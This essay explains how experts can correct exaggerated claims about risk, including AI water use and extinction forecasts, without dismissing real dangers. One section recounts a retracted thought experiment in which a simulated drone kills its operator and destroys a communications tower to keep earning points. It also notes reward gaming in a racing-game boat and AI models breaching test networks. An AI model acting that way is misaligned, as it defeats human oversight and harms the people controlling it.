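If the experiment finds no significant change in concern about fraud, debunking may have no effect on that concern, or the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect one. The effect of good news about energy on views about humanity is an example of this problem. A newspaper would probably still report that debunking is harmless.

An equivalence test can tell these apart. Before collecting any data, the researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. They then test whether they can reject both a fall at least that large and a rise at least that large. In practice, they check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. With 1,570 people per group, three possible results would look like this:

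| Estimated change in concern | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | −0.18 to −0.06 | Concern fell |
| −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.02 | −0.11 to +0.01 | Undecided |
| −0.01 | −0.08 to +0.06 | −0.07 to +0.05 | Any change is too small to matter |

An ordinary significance test would not distinguish between the last two results, because both 95% intervals include zero. Only the last is good evidence that the correction did no meaningful harm. If the true effect is exactly zero, a study with 1,570 people per group has about a 75% chance of passing the equivalence test, and one with about 1,710 per group has an 80% chance. Bayes factors, which Hou and colleagues used, can also provide evidence that there is no effect.

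The researchers should defend their choice of 0.1, which is a judgement. A change too small to affect a typical reader's behaviour could still matter if 100 million people read the same debunking and a few thousand of them then ignored a warning from their bank. Even a convincing null result would mean little if people still believed the wrong figure about water after reading the debunking.

Researchers could test whether doubt builds up with repeated corrections by sending some participants a single correction and others a new one each week for two months, then giving everyone the same accurate fraud warning.

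## Is it worse to leave an exaggeration uncorrected?

In an experiment on spillover, the people who receive no correction go on believing the exaggerated claim. The public does too when an expert stays quiet for fear of spillover. An exaggerated fear can make people give up on protecting themselves, and if somebody else later exposes the error, people can lose trust in those who warned of the danger. Spillover is a reason to stay quiet only if it does more harm than the exaggeration.

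### When fear makes people give up

In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States and Britain in late March 2020 how many others would catch the virus from one contagious person. The average answer was 28, while experts' estimates ranged from one to six.

The experiment had 3,610 participants. The researchers told one group that studies put the number at two and another group that studies put it at five. Both statements were true, because the studies disagreed. Afterwards the most common answer in each group was the number it had read. But many people still gave much higher numbers, which kept the average at about 21 in the first group and 26 in the second.

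Among people told the figure was two, 93.7% said they would probably avoid meeting people at high risk if the outbreak was still going on two months later. Among people told it was five, the share was about 2.6 percentage points lower. The two groups' average beliefs differed by about five infections, so each additional infection people expected lowered their willingness to take this precaution by about half a percentage point. It also lowered their willingness to wash their hands frequently by about a quarter of a point, but did not significantly change their willingness to work from home.

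Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect, and it can be rational. Suppose a woman has a chance *p* of catching the virus even if she stays at home, and a separate chance *q* of catching it from her friends if she sees them. Staying at home then lowers her risk by *q* × (1 − *p*). If she thinks *p* is 10% and *q* is 40%, staying at home lowers her risk by 36 percentage points. If she hears that the virus is far more infectious and revises these figures to 80% and 90%, it lowers her risk by only 18 points, so she has half as much reason to stay at home even though she is more frightened. If *p* and *q* rise by the same number of percentage points, this reversal can begin only once she thinks her total chance of catching the virus if she socialises is at least 75%.

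The estimates are less reliable than the reasoning behind them. Participants reported only what they intended to do. They overestimated infections by more than 20 on average, so at half a percentage point per infection, a full correction would raise willingness to avoid people at high risk by over ten points. Willingness couldn't have risen that much, because more than nine in ten participants already intended to do so.

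Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, tested fatalism about HIV in 70 villages in southern Malawi, and measured reported behaviour instead of intentions. Someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year, or roughly one in 1,000 each time. The median villager overestimated the risk from a single act nearly a thousandfold. Interviewers told people in half of the villages the yearly figure, then surveyed 1,292 people across all 70 one to four months later.

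After participants learned that sex was less dangerous than they had thought, sexual activity rose by an average of 15% among the nine tenths with the lower initial estimates of the risk. But it fell by 49% among the tenth with the highest estimates, who also became more likely to report having had an HIV test.

The table shows how the same fact could have opposite effects. It applies Kerwin's model to a woman who has already had unprotected sex with an infected partner four times.

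| Risk she thinks each act carries | Chance she thinks she is already infected | Risk that one more act would add |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.009 points |
| 20% | 59% | 8.2 points |
| 0.1% (about the true figure) | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

Learning the truth gives her about eleven times as much reason to be careful if she starts at 90%, where she thinks she has nothing left to lose, but removes nearly all of that reason if she starts at 20%.

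The top tenth contained only 112 people, and part of the difference came from similar people in the other villages reporting more sex than before. The reversal also appeared only among people who put the risk above 80%, much higher than the model predicts for someone with several past exposures. Kerwin points out that the COVID-19 experiment did not find fatalism concentrated among the most frightened people, where the theory predicts it. The evidence for fatalism is therefore stronger for HIV than for COVID-19, but fatalism about HIV may be limited to people who are almost certain they are doomed.

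### When people relax

Other corrections have made people less careful. In *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020) asked 928 Americans to estimate the risk of dying from COVID-19 at different ages. Participants overestimated the danger to young people about tenfold but tended to underestimate the danger to old people. Their median guess for people over 70 was less than half the true figure.

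The researchers told some participants the real risk for their age group. They then offered everyone two short videos and secretly recorded who watched to the end. Those told the risk were as likely as other participants to finish a video about protecting themselves, but 9 percentage points less likely to finish one about protecting old people, a drop of 28%. Their donations to an emergency fund for the pandemic did not change.

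A smaller follow-up experiment suggests a reason. People seemed to assume that risk rises with age in a straight line, when it rises much more steeply. After learning that their own risk was low, they typically lowered their estimate for old people too. This spillover was harmful because that estimate was already too low. In the main experiment, participants who learned both their own risk and old people's were as interested in protecting old people as those who had learned neither.

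Breast cancer provides another example. Most women with a family history of the disease overestimate their risk, according to Lerman, Lustbader and colleagues in *Effects of individualized breast cancer risk counseling*, so accurate counselling often tells them their risk is lower than they thought. In *A randomized trial of breast cancer risk counseling*, Schwartz, Rimer and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 508 women at risk to individual counselling or general health education. Less-educated women who received the counselling reported having fewer mammograms afterwards than those who received general health education. This could delay diagnosis for women at higher risk than average.

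The wider evidence on cancer is more reassuring. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* (Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 19 trials in which people were told their own estimated risk. Learning their risk had essentially no effect on whether they went for screening, and the review found no sign that false reassurance led to unhealthy habits. But it excluded trials that recruited people because of a family history of cancer, so it does not show that Schwartz and colleagues were wrong about the women they studied.

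A drop in precautions is not always bad. In one trial in the review, women who learned that their risk of breast cancer was low became more likely to plan to wait until 50 for a mammogram. In another, counselling roughly halved the odds that women would want their next cervical smear within a year. Nearly four fifths of the women in that trial were at very low risk and had little to gain from such frequent tests.

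### What makes the difference?

Most of these results make sense if people consider how much a precaution would achieve. People who think harm is almost certain, or has already happened, expect little from being careful, so a lower estimate of the risk gives them a reason to start. But people who think their precautions work have less reason to continue when they learn the risk is lower.

Two other studies from Malawi fit this distinction. In *How Beliefs About HIV Status Affect Risky Behaviors*, de Paula, Shapira and Todd found that people had fewer affairs after coming to think they were less likely to already have HIV, and so that it might not be too late for them. Their condom use did not change. *Learning from Others’ HIV Testing* found that people lowered their estimates of deaths from AIDS as others in their community learned their test results, and condom use fell.

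It also matters whom a precaution protects. A young person who stays at home during a pandemic mainly protects other people, so if she learns that she has overestimated her own risk, she loses a selfish reason to stay home. She may not have another reason unless she also knows how much danger others are in.

Exaggerated fears about AI could either discourage people from taking precautions or encourage them to. A man who believes the rumour that criminals can empty any bank account after hearing one word of the owner's voice may see no point in agreeing on a password with his family. An expert who explains that banks have other checks gives him a reason to set one up. His sister, who believes the same rumour but trusts passwords to stop the criminals, might drop hers after hearing the explanation.

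A claim that AI is certain to kill everyone could similarly discourage people from supporting safety rules. But few people are likely to be that sure. Even the audience that chose to attend Soares's talk at Harvard gave a median estimate of 70% afterwards. If fatalism begins only near certainty, as it seemed to in Malawi, lowering people's estimates would make a small, very pessimistic group more inclined to act and probably make many others less so. Whether that would be harmful depends on how large the danger is, which is disputed.

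### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

People often argue for correcting your own side's exaggerations because opponents will do more damage if they find them first. An error about glaciers is a well-known example.

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on the effects of global warming. The report said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate (quoted in The Independent). The claim stood for more than two years. In January 2010, New Scientist traced it to a 1999 interview with a scientist, not to published research, according to *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010).

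In a statement on January 20, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph, in a 938-page volume, relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would shrink faster during the century, reducing water supplies. AFP (2010) reported that the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had told reporters the day before that one wrong number would not weaken the evidence for climate change. He was right about that evidence, most of which had nothing to do with the Himalayas. But a reader could reasonably wonder what other errors the IPCC's reviewers had missed.

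Climate scientists, as well as opponents of climate science, exposed the mistake. *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, acknowledged it a day before the IPCC did and credited a post from the previous month that had already explained it. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said the date was not based on "an iota of scientific evidence" but agreed that glaciers were receding.

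*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2010), from the Yale Project on Climate Change and George Mason University, reported that Americans' concern about global warming and their trust in sources of information about it had dropped sharply over the previous year. The IPCC's admission of the glacier error can't have caused this drop, because the interviews ended on January 3, more than two weeks before the admission.

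*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) examined a different scandal, in which somebody released climate scientists' private emails without permission and critics said the emails showed misconduct. A working paper with the same title concluded that the scandal had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The emails probably don't explain the whole drop in concern, because unemployment was also rising and a dispute over health care had pushed climate change out of the news.

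In a June 2010 survey, one in four Americans remembered hearing something about the IPCC's mistakes, according to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*. Of those people, 81% could not recall any details, so only about 5% of the public remembered what the mistakes were. Only 13% said that people should not trust IPCC reports, and some of them may have thought so before the mistakes were reported. According to Big Think, the Stanford researcher Jon Krosnick thought that scientists were "overreacting" to the scandals.

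So the glacier error probably did little damage to public trust. These surveys can't show whether it would have done less if the IPCC had found the mistake itself, but there are good reasons to think so. People have more reason to believe that an organisation checks its claims if it reports its own errors than if a journalist reports them first. In the experiment on vaccine announcements, an overconfident official lost more trust than a cautious one when the truth came out, and British ministers also lost trust over BSE. But those cases concern overconfident reassurance, and nobody in them corrected the mistake early. Researchers could test the argument by showing people the same correction and attributing it either to the organisation that made the error or to one of its critics.

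### Is it right to leave a useful mistake alone?

An expert may know that a fear is exaggerated but also that it makes people behave better. Abel and colleagues describe this dilemma in the case of COVID-19. Young people who overestimated their own risk had a selfish reason to wash their hands and keep their distance, which also protected older people. Experts could preserve this benefit without lying, by leaving the mistake uncorrected. A defender of silence can fairly ask whether correcting a 25-year-old's idea of her own risk is worth risking somebody else's life.

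The best argument for correcting an exaggeration is that experts seldom know whether it is useful, and may have a better way to get the same benefit. In Malawi, exaggerated beliefs about HIV seem to have made most people more careful but the most frightened people less careful. In the American experiment, telling people the true risk to old people as well as to themselves kept them from losing interest in protecting others. It also made them 6.6 points more likely to donate than people who received no information, although this was borderline significant.

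An exaggerated fear can also lead to other false beliefs. Most people in Kerwin's survey thought unprotected sex with an infected partner always transmits HIV, yet they could see couples in which one partner stayed healthy for years. Kerwin suspects that such couples led people to believe in natural immunity, and 42% of respondents thought people with type O blood could not catch the virus. Anyone who relies on that belief is in more danger than someone who knows the true risk.

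Needless worry is also a harm. *Long-Term Evaluation of Women Referred to a Breast Cancer Family History Clinic* reports that counselling at a Manchester clinic raised the share of women with an accurate idea of their risk from 12% to 67%. Women who had overestimated their risk worried less about cancer afterwards, and the others did not become significantly more worried.

One argument for leaving an exaggeration uncorrected is that a true fact won't always motivate people as well as the mistake did. But it is especially hard to agree on which mistakes about AI are useful. A campaigner may welcome an exaggerated fear because it makes voters demand safety rules, while an AI company may think the same fear keeps people from using a helpful product. If both correct only the errors that hurt their own cause, the public has little reason to trust either.

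Others think experts owe the public accuracy whatever the effect. Kerwin defends telling villagers the true risk partly by citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics. It says that respecting people's autonomy includes not withholding information they need to make a considered judgement, unless there are compelling reasons to. On this view, a young woman is entitled to know how dangerous a virus is to her, even if she then decides to go to a party, and an expert who keeps quiet to influence her choice fails to respect her autonomy.

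The strongest objection is that her choice may harm other people. She could catch the virus at the party and infect her grandfather, who had no say in her decision. The Belmont Report allows others to obstruct people's choices when those choices are "clearly detrimental to others", so it does not support a duty to inform people regardless of the consequences. Kerwin also considered the consequences. He expected any average increase in risky sex to be small, and his plan required him to give preliminary results to two ethics boards so that they could manage any rise in infections.

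Experts can have a strict duty to be accurate without having to correct every mistake they notice. Nobody has time for that, and staying silent about a rumour is different from spreading it. The duty is stronger for someone who made the false claim or is asked about it directly. The IPCC had to correct its own date for the glaciers, however it expected the correction to affect public concern. A computer scientist who has never written about AI's water use has no duty to check Hao's figures, but if a reporter asks her whether they are right, she should not say yes just because the error helps a cause she supports.

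## How can an expert correct one error without dismissing the rest?

Suppose the reporter asks whether a chatbot really uses a bottle of water for every answer. The computer scientist can truthfully say no, but some readers will then assume that she sees nothing to worry about in AI's water use at all. To prevent this, she should:

1. Name the exact claim and where it came from.
2. Say what is wrong with it, and give the right number if there is one.
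3. Say what remains true.
4. Name the nearby risks that the correction does not affect, and the separate evidence for them.
5. Say how sure she is.
6. Put a date on anything she says about what AI cannot do.

The finished correction can follow a different order from the one used to prepare it. In *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues recommend stating the truth first if it fits into a few clear words, then mentioning the false claim once, explaining how it misleads, and restating the truth. They also advise leaving a claim alone if it is not spreading and is unlikely to do harm.

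### How strong is the case for each step?

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and some steps have much more evidence behind them than others.

Naming the exact claim being corrected has the most evidence behind it. Tags on particular false headlines made people doubt those headlines, whereas a general warning also made them slightly more doubtful of true ones. Naming the source of the claim is supported only by reasoning. If readers don't know who made a false claim, they may hold it against everyone who warns about AI.

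An expert can name the source of an error without attacking it. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that corrections work best when people are suspicious of the source or its intentions, which is useful to someone who only wants to discredit one claim. But suspicion of an organisation's motives extends to its other warnings, some of which may be true. An expert who wants to avoid this should not mention motives unless she has evidence about them.

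Calling a claim false is rarely enough. The handbook gives the example of someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, later accepts that this was untrue, and still avoids the restaurant. Corrections last longer when they explain why people believed the claim, why it is wrong and what is true instead. The handbook also recommends pointing out fallacies, partly because readers can then spot them in other subjects. This could also do harm, because readers may wrongly see the same fallacy in a sound warning.

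People who hear only that an account contains errors tend to reject some of its accurate details, which is a reason for an expert to also say what remains true. The experiment on speeches in Congress found this problem but did not test whether doing so helps.

The best evidence for naming other risks comes from the COVID-19 experiment. Americans who learned only their own risk lost interest in protecting old people, but those who also learned the risk to old people did not. A vague note may achieve less. Hoes and colleagues found that news about misinformation made Americans more sceptical of true claims, and that adding a note saying misinformation was not widespread did not reduce this effect. So the expert should name particular dangers, starting with those that readers are most likely to confuse with the claim she is correcting. If the claim is about water, for example, she should mention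 local shortages before cyberattacks. She should also cite evidence for those dangers from someone other than the discredited source, so that her correction gives readers no reason to doubt it.

In the experiment on vaccine announcements, a confident official lost more trust than a cautious one when both turned out to be wrong. Sandman (2003), in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy*, reaches a similar view from his work as a consultant. He tells officials never to call anything "safe" but to say how safe it is, and to keep the word "confident" for things they would bet their mortgage on. He also thinks sounding less sure than you are is just as bad as sounding too sure. The CDC's new text on autism made the mistake of sounding too unsure.

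Sandman believes that reassurance backfires when people are ambivalent, because they defend whichever side nobody else is defending. American regulators once required chemical plants to tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have. He says that when companies stressed how unlikely the accident was, neighbours worried, but when companies stressed how many people it could kill, neighbours soon pointed out how unlikely it was. If he is right, mentioning the remaining dangers may calm people better than dismissing them. But he is a consultant offering anecdotes, not experiments. He also advises officials to err on the alarming side, because he thinks overestimating a danger does little harm to their credibility. The research on tornado warnings gives some reason to doubt that.

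There is no direct evidence that putting a date on a claim about what AI cannot do helps, and one result suggests that it may not help much. The handbook cites a 2019 paper by Stanley, Yang and Marsh, who found that qualifying language did not influence how true people later judged a claim to be. Readers may forget a date as easily as they forget a word like "probably". But a reader who goes back to a dated statement can see how old it is.

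### A bottle of water for every answer

The bottle comes from a September 2024 Washington Post article. According to Fortune, the article gave 519 millilitres as the amount of water ChatGPT needed to write a 100-word email. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, had calculated that figure for GPT-4. It included the water that power stations consume as well as the water that cools data centres.

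Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, tries to reconstruct the calculation behind the Post's assumption that one email took 140 watt-hours of electricity. Each server drew about 10 kilowatts, so one email would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, although these servers answer many people at once. Masley thinks Ren started from a smaller model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and multiplied its energy use by 26 because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of them at a time, so the right multiplier would be about 4. Including other suspected mistakes, Masley concludes that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high.

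This is an inference, and Ren has never published his method, so an expert should not tell the public that he miscalculated. She can say that the figure no longer holds, because he and Masley agree on that. In Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, Masley says that current models use about a thirtieth as much water. Ren's newer estimate is about 15 millilitres, or a tablespoon, of which the data centre consumes roughly 5.

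Other estimates are lower still. Google puts a typical text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Ren accused the company of "hiding the critical information", according to a Verge article that Masley quotes in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave 0.32 millilitres for ChatGPT, while university researchers estimated 1 to 2 millilitres for the model GPT-4o. Undark points out that Altman did not define an average query or say whether his figure included training the model. Silicon Canals concludes that no single figure is right for every prompt, since water use varies with the model, place, season and power supply.

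Even the old figure of a bottle of water per answer was less alarming than it sounded. The average American's way of life consumes 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) of fresh water a day, according to a passage by Masley that Willison (2025) quotes. Using 1% of that, or 16 litres, would take about 31 answers a day at a bottle each, or about 1,070 at a tablespoon each.

But the water used per answer is a poor measure of how a large data centre affects the town around it. Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, acknowledges that individual data centres can stress local water systems, as other industries can. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED, in the article that Undark republished, that AI's water use is not a national crisis but will be a big problem in places already short of water. Ren no longer uses the bottle comparison, but he still works on AI's water use and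 co-wrote *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), which is about the impact of data centres on public water systems.

When experts correct an error, they should also say what remains true, as a mistake in Karen Hao's book shows. She wrote that a Google data centre planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the entire local population. That figure was apparently a thousand times too high. The corrected figure still means that one site could need more water than everyone in the town, in a country that has had nearly 15 years of drought.

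A dismissive correction of the bottle claim might read:

> The AI water scare is fake. Each answer takes a few drops.

This isn't a caricature. Masley used "fake" in his title, and Altman has called concerns about data centres' water use fake too, according to ISACA. The second sentence may be true of Google's typical prompt, but it doesn't support the first. A careful version takes longer:

> A typical chatbot answer uses about a tablespoon of water, including the water used to generate the electricity. The claim that it takes a whole bottle comes from a 2024 estimate for an older model. That estimate assumed far more electricity than chatbots now need, and the researcher who made it says it no longer applies. The tablespoon is an estimate too, because companies publish few details. Water use per answer also doesn't show whether a new data centre will strain a dry town's water supply. Some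 could, so it's reasonable to ask how much water the one near you will take.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone needed a human operator's permission to attack, and the operator sometimes refused. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

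The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he had misspoken. He said he had been describing a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The Air Force also denied running one.

Someone in a hurry might correct the story like this:

> The killer drone story was made up to scare people about AI.

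That adds a new error. Hamilton worked on AI for the Air Force and withdrew the claim himself, and there is no sign that he meant to deceive anyone. Readers who don't know where the story came from may blame AI safety researchers, who did not invent it. This version also leaves readers with nothing to replace the story, so they may wonder why a colonel said it. The thought experiment answers that question:

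> The US Air Force says it never ran a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator. The officer who described one in 2023 says he misspoke and was talking about a thought experiment. But the problem he had in mind is real. AI systems that learn by earning points sometimes find ways to earn them that their designers never intended. In 2016, OpenAI described a boat in a racing game that went round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. We can't predict what an armed drone would do from a boat in a game, but the boat's behavior is a good reason to test such a drone thoroughly.

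The boat example is useful because OpenAI observed it and the evidence has nothing to do with Hamilton. The expert also acknowledges how little a game proves about weapons, to avoid replacing one exaggeration with another. The correction includes the words "the Air Force says" because the denials come from people with an interest in ending the story. Nobody has produced evidence against those denials, but outsiders can't inspect every military simulation.

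### Reassurance with an expiry date

In March 2026, an expert could truthfully have said that no AI model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

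The expert could still have replied that the network was small and weakly defended. The institute then spent five months working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to build a much harder one, called Zero Energy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that the institute expected it to remain unbroken for some time. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) says the network had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time.

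So a reassurance that was true in March was false in April, its narrower replacement had failed by December, and the current one is narrower still. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An expert can fairly use these facts to correct anyone who says that the public version can break into any company. But they describe one test, and another test with defenders could make that correction out of date within months. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre is already telling organisations they must reassess their resilience now.

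Some reassurance lasts longer because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. If an expert tells bank customers that computer-made voices sound robotic, her advice becomes dangerous as the voices improve. She can avoid this by telling them that the bank checks more than a voice. CERN's argument about cosmic rays will likewise be as good in 50 years as it was in 2008. When an expert's only argument is about what AI can do, she can say when she last checked and what would change her mind. She might say, "As of December 2026, the models have not been tested against a network with people defending it. If they beat one, I would stop saying this."

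Claims about what AI can't do have recently gone out of date faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd thinks his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were better than most, but they also underestimated progress.

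AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September 4, four of the five forecasts it had settled were wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only correct one predicted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample. The two records are compatible if the most famous forecasters expected advances too early and most other people expected them too late.

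Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and 18 months of fast progress don't guarantee that the pace will continue. Still, an expert about to say "not for years" should know that experts have recently tended to predict AI advances later than they happened.

### Arguing against a date for extinction

"AI will kill everyone by 2030" is a forecast, so an expert who thinks it absurd can't correct it the way she would correct the claims about the bottle and the drone. She has to argue against it, starting with what the forecaster actually said. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so arguing that this isn't certain doesn't rebut Coxon's claim.

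It then helps to break the forecast into steps and say which one she doubts. The numbers here are invented:

| | Forecaster | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| If so, its goals conflict with ours | 40% | 40% |
| If both are true, it kills everyone by 2030 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Everyone dies by 2030 (the three multiplied) | 10% | 0.1% |

The critic and the forecaster differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction. But both think there is a one in five chance that a superintelligence with conflicting goals will exist by 2030, which most people would find alarming. If the critic just called the forecast nonsense, readers wouldn't learn that she agrees with much of it.

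The table also makes it easier to see which objections will still apply as AI improves. Marcus complains that nobody has explained how a clever machine would kill everyone. This objection concerns the third row, and building better machines wouldn't resolve it. His point that today's machines are not superintelligent concerns the first row and could become outdated. But splitting a forecast into many steps can make almost anything look improbable, and the steps may leave out other routes to the same disaster. For instance, people could use AI to make a weapon without any conflict between its goals and theirs.

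Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a good example of how to disagree. They compare their view with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, and treat the two as rival worldviews instead of presenting one as a blunder. They also tell readers who adopted their view because the model GPT-5 was disappointing that they may not have understood it. That is sensible, since a more impressive model might change those readers' minds back.

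The dismissive version of this correction treats the forecast as a factual error:

> AI won't kill everyone by 2030. That claim has been debunked.

The critic in the table could say this instead:

> Some AI researchers say AI could kill everyone by 2030. I think the chance is about one in a thousand, because nobody has explained how a clever machine would kill every person. Others who know the field put it far higher, and none of us can calculate it. I would raise my estimate if AI systems started evading shutdown and spreading beyond their makers' control. Even if I'm right about extinction, a powerful AI with the wrong goals could do great damage, and criminals already use AI for fraud.

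Someone who takes the danger more seriously can follow the same procedure. If a campaigner says extinction by 2030 is certain, a researcher who puts the chance at 10% also has good reason to correct the claim, and can do so without suggesting that 10% is reassuring.

### Does "unlikely" mean "ignore it"?

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that a critic who dismisses a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster as not worth worrying about makes a basic mistake in managing risk. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. One chance in a thousand of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of eight million deaths.

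Price, a philosopher, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven of the crew died. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. Price suggests a stricter standard for a danger to the whole species. He roughly estimates that commercial aviation has one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he treats that as the most risk we might accept from AI. The critic's own estimate is 10,000 times higher. Price says the comparison is very crude, and a risk per flight is different from a single risk to humanity.

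Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in Nature that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such talk fearmongering, though he doesn't say the doomsday will happen. He says that anyone who wants to set the concern aside must be extremely sure, and must allow for the chance that she is mistaken. That chance can affect her estimate of the risk more than her argument does. Suppose she thinks her argument rules out extinction completely, but accepts a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk would be 10% in that case, her overall estimate should be 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

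Taken literally, the principle seems to mean that any speculative fear deserves attention if the imagined disaster is big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of AI disasters are far from tiny.

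The second reply is weak because those probabilities are themselves in dispute. Hinton calls such figures wild guesses, and the mugger could claim a large probability too. The argument then rests mostly on expertise. Many leading AI scientists are worried, so the fear isn't something a stranger invented on the spot. But Marcus doubts that AI researchers know much about how everyone on Earth might die, which is a different subject from how to build AI.

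Price's argument is most convincing as a case for investigating risks. CERN published a safety review in response to fears that its collider would create a black hole, then switched the collider on. Investigating a danger usually costs much less than banning a technology, so it needs less evidence to justify it. A critic can accept this and still argue that extinction gets too much attention compared with fraud, because money and time are limited. But she has to compare the two, since showing that extinction is unlikely doesn't settle which deserves more attention.

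### What a careful correction costs

The careful correction about water is 100 words long, compared with 12 for the dismissive one. Masley's corrections are far longer, and Pirate Wires jokes that they are not designed for modern attention spans. His title "The AI Water Issue Is Fake" is easy to repeat, but it leaves out what he says about local water systems. Silicon Canals admits that the honest answer about water is less memorable than the claim about the bottle.

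A careful correction also has to repeat the exaggerated claim. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, repeating it does little damage, even when readers had not heard it before. They are more concerned that a correction keeps people talking about a subject someone else chose. An expert who thinks fraud is a bigger danger than extinction may do more good by giving an interview about fraud than by correcting a claim about extinction.

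Naming the remaining risks might frighten people about something they had never considered, or make the correction sound half-hearted. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI.

Editors will also shorten what the expert gives them and may cut the part about remaining risks. She can make this harder by putting the correction and the main remaining risk in one sentence. Sandman recommends putting good news in a subordinate clause, which here would give: "Although a chatbot answer takes a tablespoon of water and not a bottle, a big data centre can still strain a dry town's supply." This 24-word sentence leaves out the source of the mistake and the uncertainty, but an editor can't cut the warning without leaving an incomplete sentence.
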